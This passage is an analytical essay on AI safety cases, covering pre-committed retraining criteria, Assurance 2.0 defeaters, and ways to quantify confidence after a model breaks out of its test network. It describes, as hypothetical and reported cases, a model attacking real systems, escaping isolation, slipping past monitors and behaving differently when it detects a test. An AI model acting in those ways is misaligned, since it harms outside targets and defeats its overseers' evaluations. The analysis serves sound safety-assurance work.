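The last step of Heuer's method, listing signs to watch for, comes close to setting decision criteria in advance, but the analysts in the tribe trial did not use it very critically. Eighteen of the 25 trained analysts listed a total of 68 signs. Of these, 22 could support their conclusion, 19 could count against it, and 27 could do either. The trial did not test whether such a list makes people more willing to change their minds.

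A developer can set a sharper criterion before a re-run test. In the worked example, a sincerely mistaken model attacks in one re-run out of ten despite proof that the target is real, and a reckless model attacks in seven out of ten. The developer could plan 25 re-runs and commit to retraining the model if it attacks in ten or more. If the assumed rates are right, the developer would misjudge either kind of model in fewer than one in a thousand such sets of 25. The developer should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, for the same reason it should fix the discount on old tests in advance.

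Criteria are useful only if people follow them. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with an invented safety argument in which a developer promises to take its model offline within a day if it is no longer safe. A successful drill supports the promise, but executives might ignore the procedure when a shutdown would be expensive. The AI panel gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut down. That figure deserves little weight because of how the panel worked, but the objection is sensible. A developer could answer it by giving an outside body the power to order the shutdown.

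### How safety cases handle new evidence

Safety cases need a way to handle failures that contradict them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter form of safety case, in which developers search systematically for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they answered each one. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require the developer to have considered every credible objection and to be confident that none would change the decision.

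Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to the claim that a frontier model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, which an AI break-in can illustrate:

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim directly. A break-in during testing does this to the claim that models under test cannot reach outside systems.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by showing that the search of the test logs missed a batch of transcripts.
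- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. Good test scores support a claim about real use less well if the model can tell when it is in a test.

The developer then has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. This could protect against both overreaction and neglect. A failure, however frightening, doesn't change the safety case unless it affects a claim in the argument, and one that contradicts a central claim has to stay on the list until somebody resolves it, even if it is dull and press coverage stops. This protection depends on the claims being broad enough, because a developer could write a case so narrowly that embarrassing failures always fall outside it.

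One failure can remove much more confidence than it seems to. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Engineers who have good reason to be 95% confident that an aircraft system has no critical faults can expect about ten times as many further hours without failure. A single critical failure would disprove the belief that supports this longer forecast. Engineers get such prior confidence from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody yet has for a large language model.

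### Putting a number on confidence

The simplest measure counts the defeaters (doubts about an assurance case) that the developer has resolved. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), a score of 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine of ten known defeaters. This count can mislead, because a developer who adds 90 trivial defeaters and resolves them all improves the score to 99|100, even if the one left unresolved is an unexplained break-in.

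Barrett and colleagues instead gave each part of the argument a probability. In a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, because 0.993 to the power of 7 is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in parts that concern the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

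Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented this calculation, now argue against its general use in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), because it always gives very low confidence in the final claim and takes almost no account of how the argument fits together. Their new method treats claims differently according to how they support the conclusion. For example, a developer might be 90% confident that its test network is isolated and 90% confident that a monitor would stop any attack that got out. If the two are independent, confidence in the safety claim is 81% when it needs both and 99% when either is enough. If the developer doesn't know whether they would fail together, it can claim only 90% confidence that at least one works.

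How much a break-in through an open internet connection weakens a safety case depends on the other safeguards. If isolation was the only safeguard, the safety case fails. If there was also a separate monitor, confidence falls from 99% to 90%, unless the break-in shows that the monitor failed too.

### False precision and delay

Barrett and colleagues report that of 19 practitioners interviewed about safety cases, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce a complicated judgement to a single figure. A review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found that some of the proposed quantitative methods can give implausible results, and that supporters of the methods usually offer examples rather than controlled tests.

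Verbal estimates of likelihood can be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, before which officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They accept that numbers can also do harm, as managers' overconfident estimates did before the *Challenger* disaster. They therefore recommend checking the logic first and using numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. Likelihood bands also help, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend them particularly for rare or new events with little data. The useful result of the worked example is that recklessness is the leading explanation under both assumptions about the re-run, though readers should not take the 81% for recklessness literally.

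Careful procedures need not delay the response to a failure, because a developer can act before explaining it. Anthropic needed about six weeks to get from its first reading to its full reassessment, and a model that attacks real companies could do a lot of damage in that time, but Anthropic had paused its evaluations before it published either account. Criteria set in advance can also make a response faster, because nobody has to argue about the threshold during the emergency.

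The assessment can also cover only a short period at first. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that an aircraft maker initially needs assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, and can extend it as experience accumulates. A developer could similarly restore access to a model for a few closely watched users while the re-run tests continue. Barrett and colleagues suggest dealing first with the doubts that would do most damage to the argument, are most likely to be right and take least effort to settle. For a model that has attacked a real system, the first step would probably be to check whether other test machines still have an open connection, since this takes hours rather than weeks.
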